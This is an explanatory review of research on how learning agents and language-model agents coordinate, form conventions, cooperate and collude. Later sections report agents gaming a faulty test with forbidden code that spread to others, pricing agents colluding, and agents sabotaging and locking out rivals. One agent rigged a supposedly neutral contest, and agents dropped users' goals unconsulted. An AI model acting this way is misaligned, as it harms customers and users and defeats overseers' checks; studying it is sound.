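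Crowding can determine whether independent learners succeed. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yamaguchi, 2025) trained agents to reach a single goal on square grids with sides of 8 to 32 cells. The number of agents ranged from 3% to 50% of the number of cells. Each agent earned a reward of 1 for arriving and lost 0.005 per step, and the group succeeded only if every agent arrived.

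Agents coordinated reliably on small grids with few agents. Success fell sharply towards zero as density rose, and agents did worse on larger grids at the same density. Between these extremes, agents gained and lost coordination. Sixteen agents on a 16-by-16 grid soon learned to arrive at about the same time, but 18 agents on a 24-by-24 grid repeatedly learned this and lost it again. Yamaguchi attributes the relapses to the agents' changing behaviour, which kept altering the conditions the others had adapted to.

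These learners shared one neural network and one store of experiences, so each benefited from what the others had tried, although Yamaguchi calls them fully independent. The only lasting difference between them was a label telling each agent which one it was. When Yamaguchi removed the labels, learning became steady but the agents no longer coordinated at any density.

Central learning can do worse than independent learning. Atif and Atif compared the two in a game where two predators chase two prey. Each independent predator learned values for its own five moves, while the central version learned values for all 25 combinations of the pair's moves. After 200,000 practice games, central learning had done worse for both predators and prey. Centrally trained predators took up to 18 steps longer to catch their prey and coordinated no better than independent ones.

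Central learning helped in one case, when both predators carried out the best-rated combination of moves instead of each averaging over what its partner might do. On a small grid with fast prey and no limit on stamina, this cut the time to capture by 42%. It never helped on a larger grid, probably because in at least 80% of the situations they met, the predators had never tried the combination they rated best. The number of combinations also grows rapidly with the number of agents, reaching almost ten million for ten agents with five moves each.

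This comparison may understate the value of central learning, because one predator could catch prey alone, so teamwork was optional. The results also depended on a small programming choice, how independent agents chose between equally rated moves, which changed the winning method in four of six settings on the larger grid. When these agents always took the first move listed, they all tended to go right, which gave them an accidental convention.

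Many researchers train agents centrally but have them act independently. During training, a shared "critic" receives every agent's observations and actions and estimates how well the agents are doing. Each agent uses these estimates to improve and later acts on its own observations. Because the shared critic shapes what the agents do, their training is centrally controlled. Their success is therefore not evidence for local learning, even if they have no leader when they act.

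### Learning to communicate

Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer note that much of the research on how neural networks learn to communicate relies on central training, and that agents trained without it perform worse and less stably. In *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020) avoided central training. In each of 120,000 rounds, one of ten agents sent one of four signals to a neighbour, then each of the two chose one of four actions, and both earned a reward if their actions matched. A penalty for repeating an action too often kept the agents from ignoring the signals and always choosing the same action.

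Agents developed a nearly uniform code when everyone could meet everyone, and also on random networks. On rings, with or without a few long-distance links, they formed local dialects, and some used different codes for sending and receiving. Adding more long-distance links led them towards a shared code. In Centola and Baronchelli's experiment, people also stayed divided on rings but, unlike the agents, didn't agree on random networks.

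The agents on the ring earned the highest average rewards even though they shared the least. They avoided the penalty by varying their actions, but they made poor use of the signals. Anyone who looked only at rewards would have concluded that the ring produced the best communication.

### When cooperation is costly

In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues modeled a social dilemma as a simple video game. Two agents gathered apples and could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from the game. They learned to leave each other alone when apples were plentiful and fired more often when apples were scarce.

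Julien Perolat and colleagues studied a larger commons the same year, in which apples grew back faster where more were left nearby. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* that agents in this game usually harvest clumsily at first, then become skilled enough to exhaust the apples, and eventually learn to hold back. In Perolat and colleagues' experiments, part of the recovery came from agents using the beam to keep others away, so the apples lasted longer but the agents were less peaceful.

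Caftory and colleagues' own solution rewards agents using a shared model trained on judgements of whole games. The agents act on what they can see, but the judgements cover the entire population, so this too is a form of central control.

### Agents that influence each other's learning

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA), changed the learning rule. An ordinary learner treats its opponent as fixed when it adjusts its behaviour, whereas a LOLA agent also considers how its adjustment will affect what the opponent learns next.

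Let *V*₁ and *V*₂ be the two agents' expected rewards, and suppose one number, *θ*₁ or *θ*₂, describes each agent's behaviour. A LOLA agent changes *θ*₁ in proportion to

∂*V*₁/∂*θ*₁ + *η* × (∂*V*₁/∂*θ*₂) × (∂²*V*₂/∂*θ*₁∂*θ*₂),

where *η* is the size of the opponent's learning step. An ordinary learner uses only the first term. The rest multiplies what the agent would gain from a change in the opponent by the agent's influence on that change.

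A repeated prisoner's dilemma with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 shows the effect. The opponent cooperates with probability *y*. The agent cooperates with probability *p* if the opponent cooperated in the previous round and *q* if the opponent defected. All three probabilities start at 0.5.

The opponent earns 3(*py* + *q*(1 − *y*)) − *y* per round on average, so it gains by cooperating more only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than a third. At the start *p* and *q* are equal, and the opponent learns to defect. The agent is under these pressures to change *p* and *q*, with *η* = 0.1:

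| | Ordinary learning | LOLA's extra term | Total for LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating after cooperation, *p* | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Cooperating after defection, *q* | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

An ordinary learner lowers both probabilities, because cooperating reduces its own reward whatever the opponent did. A LOLA agent raises *p* and lowers *q*, which moves it towards tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move. Once *p* is far enough above *q*, the opponent learns to cooperate. If the agents meet only once, neither can respond to the other's move, so the extra term is zero.

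In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of ordinary learners usually ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat and cooperated. LOLA also earned the highest average reward in a tournament of learning methods.

But LOLA needs a lot of information and computation. An agent must know the opponent's payoffs and how it learns, and must know or estimate its current strategy. According to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters in the network. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) points out that LOLA also considers only the agent's immediate effect on the opponent's learning.

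Later methods reduced these demands. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, gave agents long records of past play that let them detect how others were learning. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation with ordinary reinforcement learning by varying the opponents. Their agents played half of their 100-round games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies drawn at random, without being told which kind of opponent they faced.

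Weis and colleagues traced how cooperation arose by training agents in separate stages:

1. An agent trained against many fixed strategies learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and adapt to it.
2. A new agent trained against this adaptable one learned to extort it, by behaving in a way that made cooperation the other's best reply while keeping most of the gains.
3. When two extorting agents met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and continued training moved both towards cooperation.

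Both agents learned to defect if they trained only against each other, because they had no need to learn to adapt during a game. They also learned to defect if they knew from the start whom they were playing, because they had no need to work out the opponent's strategy. Cooperation therefore depended on a mixture of opponents that the researchers had chosen.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used training to find a learning rule instead of writing one by hand. An agent with their rule, DUOS, uses only its own payoffs and the moves it sees. Two DUOS agents cooperated in 99.8% of the final rounds of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Against an ordinary learner, a DUOS agent cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds, while the learner cooperated in 92.9%.

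DUOS achieved this by continually changing its strategy. When Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS fixed at its final strategy from the first match, the ordinary learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The cooperation between copies is less surprising given that, during training, each copy received credit for the average of both copies' rewards, which removed the conflict of interest between them.

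| Method | What an agent must know about the other | With a copy of itself | With a simpler learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Payoffs, learning rule, and strategy or an estimate of it | Learns tit-for-tat | Earns more than the other |
| Weis and colleagues' mixed training | Moves during the game | Learns to cooperate | Extorts an agent that adapts |
| DUOS | Moves during each match | Cooperates | Exploits it |

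The results are less reliable than the table suggests. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the published performance of two other methods, Advantage Alignment and LOQA, and left both out of their tournament. In a more complex game, DUOS learned much like an ordinary learner and showed no sign of influencing its opponent.

These experiments also involve only two players, which makes it easy for each to reward or punish the other. In a group of 100 that shares the benefits of cooperation equally, an agent that punishes one defector by no longer contributing also harms the other 98 members.

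### Learned reputations

Agents in a larger group can use reputation to reward or punish particular individuals. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let ten agents learn how to judge one another and use those judgements. In each round, the program paired agents at random, and one could give up some of its own reward to help the other. Each agent rated all the others between −1 and 1 and shared its ratings with its neighbours in a network.

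The method, COOPER, has one component that combines neighbours' ratings with the agent's own and another that updates a partner's rating after the two have met. Both learn from the rewards the agent earns, without a fixed rule for what counts as good behaviour. COOPER agents reached high levels of cooperation on several kinds of network, while agents using a standard learning method without reputation ended up defecting. Cooperation dropped when Song and colleagues removed the neighbours' ratings, and it did not emerge when they removed the updates from direct experience.

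A single COOPER agent could also lead nine others to cooperate. These nine defected against anyone rated 0.5 or lower. Everyone started at 0 and each act of cooperation raised a rating by 0.25, so an agent had to cooperate three times before a partner who relied only on direct experience would cooperate back. COOPER learned to keep cooperating while its partners defected. It gave good ratings to those who then cooperated, and as these ratings spread through the network, the others began to cooperate among themselves.

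The norms that COOPER agents developed were often strange. When all agents were connected, they tended to defect against partners they had just cooperated with and to cooperate with those they had just defected against. The design also favours agreement, because it pulls each agent's ratings towards its neighbours' average and has all agents share their actual ratings. The experiments therefore don't show that reputation would survive if agents could gain by lying.

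### How many neighbours, and what to know about them

In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) had 32 agents learn to play the prisoner's dilemma from their own rewards. Cooperating gave the opponent five times what the cooperator gave up, and each agent saw its current opponent's last move. Mutual defection was more common on denser networks and on those with shorter paths between agents. On random networks, most runs ended in complete mutual defection when more than 20% of the possible links existed, a threshold of about six neighbours per agent.

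This is close to the *b*/*c* > *k* rule for agents who imitate, but the cause is different. An agent learns to cooperate if its opponents cooperate in return. The more neighbours it has, the less likely its next opponent is to respond as the last one did, and the less it can expect to gain later from cooperating now.

When agents could choose their opponents, knowing more about them sometimes reduced cooperation. Mutual cooperation became common when agents saw only an opponent's last move, but fell below 30% of interactions when they also knew the opponent's identity. A defector then only had to learn to exploit one victim, while a cooperative agent, which many others chose as a partner, had to learn to retaliate against each defector separately. Showing agents an opponent's last five or ten moves largely removed the problem, because the agents then relied more on how the opponent behaved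 than on who it was.

### How much the future must count

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated how much agents must value the future for cooperation to be stable. The discount factor *γ* is the weight an agent gives to a reward one round later. It ranges from 0 for an agent that ignores the future to almost 1 for a very patient one.

Suppose two agents cooperate after rounds in which both made the same choice and defect after rounds in which they differed. An agent that defects once saves *c* now. In the next round both defect, which costs it *b* − *c*, and then they cooperate again. Cooperation is therefore stable if *γ*(*b* − *c*) > *c*. The table applies this condition and two others to *c* = 1 and a normal benefit of 3:

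| What follows a defection | Condition for stable cooperation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same partner defects in the next round | *γ* > *c*/(*b* − *c*) | *γ* > 0.5 |
| Later partners refuse to help, if they know the agent's reputation (probability *q*) | *γq* > *c*/*b* | *γ* > 0.67 if *q* = 0.5 |
| The environment deteriorates and cooperation yields a smaller benefit | *γ* > *c*/(difference in benefit) | *γ* > 0.67 if the benefit falls to 1.5 |

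These conditions look easy for patient agents to meet because they assume that the consequences come in the next round. But if an agent's *γ* is 0.97 per year, a benefit that arrives in 30 years counts for only 40% of its value.

Stable cooperation is much harder to achieve in large groups. Suppose each contribution is multiplied by *r*_A in a healthy environment or *r*_B in a degraded one, and all *k* members share the result equally. Defectors make degradation more likely, and recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Geng and colleagues found that cooperation is stable only if *k* < *r*_A + *γ*(*r*_A − *r*_B), where *γ* measures how patient the members are. With factors of 3 and 1.5 and *γ* = 0.9, cooperation is stable only in groups of up to four. For 100 members, each unit contributed in a healthy environment would have to produce more than 50 units of benefit, however patient the members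 are.

Even when cooperation is stable, learners may not reach it, because defection can be stable too. Geng and colleagues found that agents can escape defection by chance when they learn from small, unrepresentative samples of experience. In a stag hunt, the average time between these escapes grows exponentially with sample size, much like the wait for simultaneous mistakes in the proofs about large populations. Agents that rarely explore spend more time cooperating than defecting when cooperation is also the safer option.

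### Simulated climate negotiations

*AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (2022) introduced RICE-N, which combines reinforcement learning with a model of the world economy and climate. Each region is an agent that decides, typically every five years, how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to trade and what tariffs to charge. The regions can negotiate before making these decisions.

Tianyu Zhang and colleagues presented a later version at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They compared no negotiation with a system in which pairs of regions offered each other emission cuts, and with one in which regions could join a climate club of the kind William Nordhaus proposed. Both systems reduced warming considerably while lowering production only slightly. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), clubs backed by tariffs were self-sustaining in the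 settings tested.

Agreements in RICE-N can restrict a region's later actions, so the program prevents regions from breaking their promises. The simulation can compare agreements that countries keep, but it can't show whether real countries would keep them. The regions also negotiate under rules the researchers provide, which goes well beyond local learning.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes a simulated economy without a central planner, in which companies and investors learn from experience. When they were made to take account of one another's learning, the economy moved towards better outcomes for society. But someone has to give them that learning rule, and real companies have no obligation to use it.

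### Cooperation at other people's expense

Agents that learn to cooperate can harm people outside their group. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated competing firms that each used a reinforcement-learning program to set prices. Each program received the previous prices and its own firm's profit. The programs could not exchange messages, and nobody instructed them to collude.

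In the main version, two firms each had costs of 1 per unit. The price would have been about 1.47 under ordinary competition and about 1.92 under a perfect cartel. The programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and both gradually returned to high prices. The firms were in a prisoner's dilemma and solved it by punishing defection, but their customers paid more. Collusion weakened with more firms, though four firms still earned about 56% of the extra profit.

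The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far too slow for most companies to try with real customers. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) also argued that programs can settle on high prices simply because they explore too little to discover that undercutting is profitable. Geng and colleagues found a similar effect in a prisoner's dilemma with no memory of earlier rounds. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, agents that initially value cooperation highly enough can keep cooperating if they choose at random less than 42% of the time, even though defection would give a higher payoff. The programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations punished undercutting, which suggests that too little exploration doesn't fully explain their high prices.

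Language models can also learn to collude, and there is some evidence of collusion by pricing software in real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations and inferred from sudden changes in pricing behaviour when a station had started using such software. In areas with two competing stations, profit margins rose when both appeared to have adopted it, but not when only one did.

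## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

The pricing programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations started with no information about markets and needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to keep prices high. A language-model agent, a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, needs far less practice because the model has already been trained on vast amounts of human text. The model usually stays the same during an experiment, so agents adapt only through the text they receive, such as earlier results and other agents' messages. Researchers can therefore control exactly what information each agent gets about the others.

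### Following the majority

Groups of language-model agents can agree on an arbitrary choice without being told to. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025), agents chose between two meaningless options, the letters k and z. Half of the group started with each letter. The program then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it every other agent's current choice, and prompted it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and got no reward for agreeing.

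Nine of the ten models followed the same formula. Let *m* be the share of the group supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second. The probability that an agent picks the first option is then

½ × (1 + tanh(*βm*)),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β*, called the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. Physicists use the same formula for atoms in a magnet, which tend to line up with one another.

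If 60% of a group support the first option, *m* is 0.2. With *β* = 1, an agent picks that option about 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. With *β* = 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the majority grows as more agents revise. If *β* is below 1, majorities shrink towards an even split.

Larger groups need a stronger pull (a higher *β*) to reach complete agreement. With *β* = 3, an agent that sees everyone else on the first option still picks the second about once in 400 times. Such slips rarely disturb a group of 30, but in a group of 1,000, two or three agents are on the second option at any time. The chance of a slip is about e^(−2*β*), so complete agreement in a group of *N* agents is likely only if *β* is above roughly half the natural logarithm of *N*. That threshold is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

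For most models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew, which limited the size of group that could agree in a reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. All ten models date from mid-2024 or earlier. Among them, the more capable ones could agree in larger groups, so current models probably have higher limits.

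Every agent saw the whole group's choices, so this was not local learning. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, also points out that the choice had no correct answer and no practical consequence. The experiment therefore tests whether a group can agree, but not whether it would choose well or keep cooperating when cooperating leaves individual agents worse off.

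### Conventions learned from one partner at a time

Agents can also form a convention when they have only local information. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used the version of the naming game that Centola and Baronchelli had run with human participants. In each encounter, two of 24 agents simultaneously chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a memory of its last five encounters and had no information that it belonged to a larger group.

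Groups settled on one letter with each of the four models, and with three of them they did so within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

Although the letters were equally good, some won far more often than others, even with models that showed no significant preference in their first choice. With Llama 3.1 and the letters Q and M, agents began with M 51% of the time. They then nearly always kept a letter that had worked and dropped one that hadn't, but after failing with both, they favored M. Agents that had failed with M and then Q returned to M 85% of the time, while those that had failed in the opposite order returned to Q only 45% of the time. This raised the share choosing M to 56% by the third encounter, and its lead grew in later encounters.

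The same imbalance affected how many committed agents were needed to replace an established letter. The necessary share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25% in Centola and colleagues' experiment with people. Groups using Llama 3.1 abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. A tipping point measured in people is therefore a poor guide to the tipping point for language models.

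Critics objected that the models' training data might have included descriptions of the naming game, in which case the results would reveal nothing new. Flint Ashery and colleagues replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the initially unbiased agents had also developed collective biases. This is a good answer with regard to the biases, because repeating the textbook result would not explain a preference for M over Q.

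In that experiment, any agent could meet any other. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) instead placed 16 agents on eight networks where each agent had three neighbours, and varied how many encounters the agents remembered. Some networks consisted of tight clusters, while others mixed the agents more evenly.

| | Final success rate of pairs, memory of 2 | Final success rate of pairs, memory of 10 | Rounds to settle, memory of 2 | Rounds to settle, memory of 10 |
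|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed networks | 99.6% | 85.2% | 419 | 615 |
| Clustered networks | 94.2% | 89.1% | 926 | 190 |

A long memory helped clustered groups settle quickly, but on several letters at once. Agents that linked two clusters did worst, since they kept meeting partners who used different letters. A long memory kept those conflicting encounters on record. As in Centola and Baronchelli's experiment with people, neighbours could match most of the time while the population stayed divided.

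Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with two learning rules. The choices were closer to best response, which picks whatever recent partners chose most often, than to reinforcement learning, which repeats whatever has earned the most. The agents could not see what others earned, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would copy more successful agents.

### Agreement on an option that members disfavour

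A group's choice can differ from what its members would choose alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) followed up on the naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, using pairs of words with social meanings. To simulate groups too large to run directly, they recorded how likely a model was to pick each word after each of the 1,365 possible histories of up to five encounters.

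Interaction between agents could strengthen a preference, create one or reverse it. A single agent using Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". When the options were "her" and "his", groups using two of the models settled on "her" and groups using the other two settled on "his", although the models' first choices were nearly the same.

Larger groups were more predictable. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet "African" won in 60% of groups of three, 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and practically all groups of 1,000. Someone who tested only one agent, or a few small groups, would not have predicted this. Unlike De Marzo's large groups, most of these reached agreement, probably because an agent in the naming game remembers five encounters however large the group is, while De Marzo's agents had to take in a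 longer list of choices as the group grew.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) again studied agents that see everyone's choices, but this time the models already leaned toward one of the options. They added this leaning, *h*, to the earlier formula, which becomes ½ × (1 + tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*))).

Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent picks its preferred option 60% of the time, so the group moves towards that option. But if 90% of the group start on the other option, an agent picks its preferred one only 6% of the time. That is less than the 10% who currently support it, so support falls further and the group stays with the other option. If the leaning *h* were 0.4, an agent would pick its preferred option 17% of the time, and the group would move back towards it.

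For the model Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 of about 100 pairs of options fell within the range where a group can get stuck on the less favoured option. Its groups always returned to choosing renewable energy over fossil fuels, but could remain on the less favoured side of a question about gender. When De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues added 35 agents that supported that side and never switched to a group of 50, the group adopted it and kept it after those agents had left. In the University of Konstanz's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, De Marzo compares this to people compromising on something none of them would have chosen alone.

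These experiments compare a group's choice with its members' leanings, which may be wrong. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports a test that had a correct answer. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held facts of its own that together favoured the right one. Groups using Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups using its other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent given all the facts was almost always right. The agents either didn't share the facts that only they knew or didn't argue for them once the others seemed to agree.

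### Working together

Working together takes more than agreement. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to combine their efforts. In conflict, agents work against each other because their goals differ. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, usually at someone else's expense.

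Agents work together most easily when their tasks hardly depend on one another. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on each. Using the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, while agents working independently found 21, using about a quarter as much computation. About half of the group's discoveries were in code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods used about the same computation per flaw. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from its freedom to choose where to search, though its members also built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw.

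Anthropic then had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a fantasy game, a task in which one agent's code affects everyone else's. Agents using the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of changes that clashed with one another and never became part of the shared program. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such clashes mainly by staying out of one another's files. Only agents using Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and completed most of their changes.

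The games were poor in every case. Instructions that assigned roles or named one agent chief executive made little difference. Putting one agent in charge is therefore not enough to make agents coordinate well.

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared agents with people on a simpler task. Each member of a group of 2 to 17 picked a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. Members couldn't communicate. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low and, in half the games, by how much.

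The agents changed their numbers too much. When the total was 20 too high, groups of people lowered it by about 15 on average, while groups of agents lowered it by about 28 and overshot. In large groups, 19% of the people kept the same number for a whole game when they knew the size of the error, which made the total steadier for everyone else. No agent ever did this. People also improved from game to game, but most groups of agents didn't.

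Groups of two or three people who knew the size of the error needed 4.3 rounds on average, compared with 5.0 to 13.8 for groups of agents. But when small groups knew only the direction of the error, all the models were faster than the people. The models were older ones, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3. Extra training made another model more likely to keep its number, so at least part of the weakness can be corrected.

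### Shared resources and markets

A shared resource adds a temptation to take too much. In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues tested this with GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource such as a lake with 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If each agent catches 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and the stock recovers fully. If each tries to catch 12, the stock recovers to only 80 tonnes after the first month and 40 after the second, and runs out in the third.

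Even the best models of the time made the resource last a full year in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to one another, and when Piatti and colleagues prompted them to consider what would happen if every agent acted the same way.

More capable models didn't always cooperate better. In 2025, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, including some of the GovSim researchers, had agents play a game in which they could contribute to a common fund and join an institution that punished free-riders. Models trained to reason at length often contributed less than simpler ones. Fixed neighbours helped people keep cooperating in Rand and colleagues' online games, but *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports that they don't reliably help language-model agents do so.

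Anthropic found a similar problem with much newer models. Its agents had to submit jobs to a computer system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Sending more requests may have helped an agent as long as the others didn't do the same, much as adding cattle to Hardin's shared pasture helps a herder as long as the other herders don't add more too.

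A market could in theory allocate scarce resources better, because buyers economise when prices rise, but that works only if someone changes the prices. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in a simulated town in Nepal, where they earned wages, ran businesses and could set prices. When 12 times as many tourists arrived, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its previous level. Wages barely changed, and owners changed the price of only about 0.3% of the items for sale.

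Money that went directly to households didn't circulate either. Regmi and colleagues gave 20 agents 5,000 rupees each, and about 13 days later the agents had spent only 3% of it. People typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall. The economy did change over longer periods. Agents' wealth rankings hardly moved in two simulated weeks but shifted noticeably in 26 weeks, though Regmi and colleagues ran the longer simulation only once.

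This stagnation may come partly from the design, because the program gave every item a starting price and agents seldom used the command to change it. Regmi and colleagues didn't test whether a reminder would have helped. Replacing the language model changed every outcome they measured, so the results might differ again with another model. Still, the result fits with *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), in which agents traded in a standard laboratory auction and ended up further from the competitive outcome than human traders do.

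### Conflict and collusion

Anthropic studied conflict by giving three agents incompatible instructions. Each had to translate the same working program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon treated one another as deliberate opponents. Agents shut down one another's programs, locked rivals out of the system and disguised their own code as someone else's.

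The outcome of the conflict depended on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, in which the agents stopped fighting and often asked a human to decide. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled after four hours. Capability alone doesn't explain the difference, because agents using the two Mythos models sometimes locked the others out before making peace.

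In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to hold a contest to see which language made the program run fastest. The agents created this small institution themselves, and the losers accepted the result. But one agent had looked for measures of speed that would seem neutral while favouring its own language. The losers also gave up what their users had asked for, without consulting them.

Agents needed even less encouragement to collude. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each aiming to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one watched the public price list and matched one another's prices to the penny.

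*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites similar results for agents that decide how much to produce, along with a study in which only strict enforcement of the rules curbed collusion. Many of these experiments involve just two agents, so they don't show how easily agents in a large market would collude. Outside such games, agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic coordinated without permission in 2026 in settings meant to keep them apart, as Anderson describes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

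### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could pass only by writing code specifically to satisfy that test, which its instructions forbade. It could also report the fault.

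Team members could read a shared record of what the others had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. The record had a large effect:

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| The record shows only honest work | 4% |
| The record shows an accepted cheat | 94% |
| The record shows a cheat that an AI reviewer has almost always rejected | 34% |
| New problem with an empty record, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
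| New problem with an empty record, after an earlier empty record | 32% |

Agents also cheated without an example to copy. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members that didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68.

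Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, which would explain why they copied the same code less often when the record no longer showed that the system had accepted it. Agents also learn a working method from the cheat, which would explain why many copied one even after a reviewer had rejected it. Detecting a cheat is therefore not enough to prevent copying if other agents can still read it.

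One example was often enough to spread cheating. With GPT-4.1, one accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9% to 86%, and three raised it only slightly further, to 94%. In this respect cheating spread more like a virus than like a new convention, which usually needs support from several neighbours or a sizeable committed minority.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours without a label showing whether the system had accepted it. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. In the next round, 11% of the others cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule.

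Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When honest agents in the networks pointed out the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12% instead of reaching 30%. But in teams whose record already contained an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Cheating also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

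### Why near-identical agents agree easily and fail together

Agents that use the same model and receive similar text tend to make the same choice, even when they have a huge number of options. In one of Anthropic's game-building teams, 18 of 30 agents named their version of the code "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half built one of two kinds of program and ran into similar problems.

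This similarity makes agreement easy. Two people who have to meet in a city but can't contact each other must guess where the other will go, whereas two copies of a model can each pick the first place they generate and will probably meet.

But it also removes the protection that large numbers usually provide. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 5% chance of misjudging a situation. If their errors are independent, the chance that ten or more make the same mistake is about 3%, and the chance that half of them do is practically zero. If they all respond identically, there is a 5% chance that all 100 are wrong. The average number of errors is five in both cases, but failure of the whole system is a realistic risk only in the second.

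The proofs about conventions also assume that players make mistakes independently. If 100 players each err independently once in 100 rounds, the 42 simultaneous mistakes needed to leave the better convention occur about once in 10⁵⁶ rounds. If all 100 always err together, enough mistakes occur once in 100 rounds. Identical agents might err together and could then leave a bad convention just as quickly, so the proofs are of little use for predicting how stable their conventions would be.

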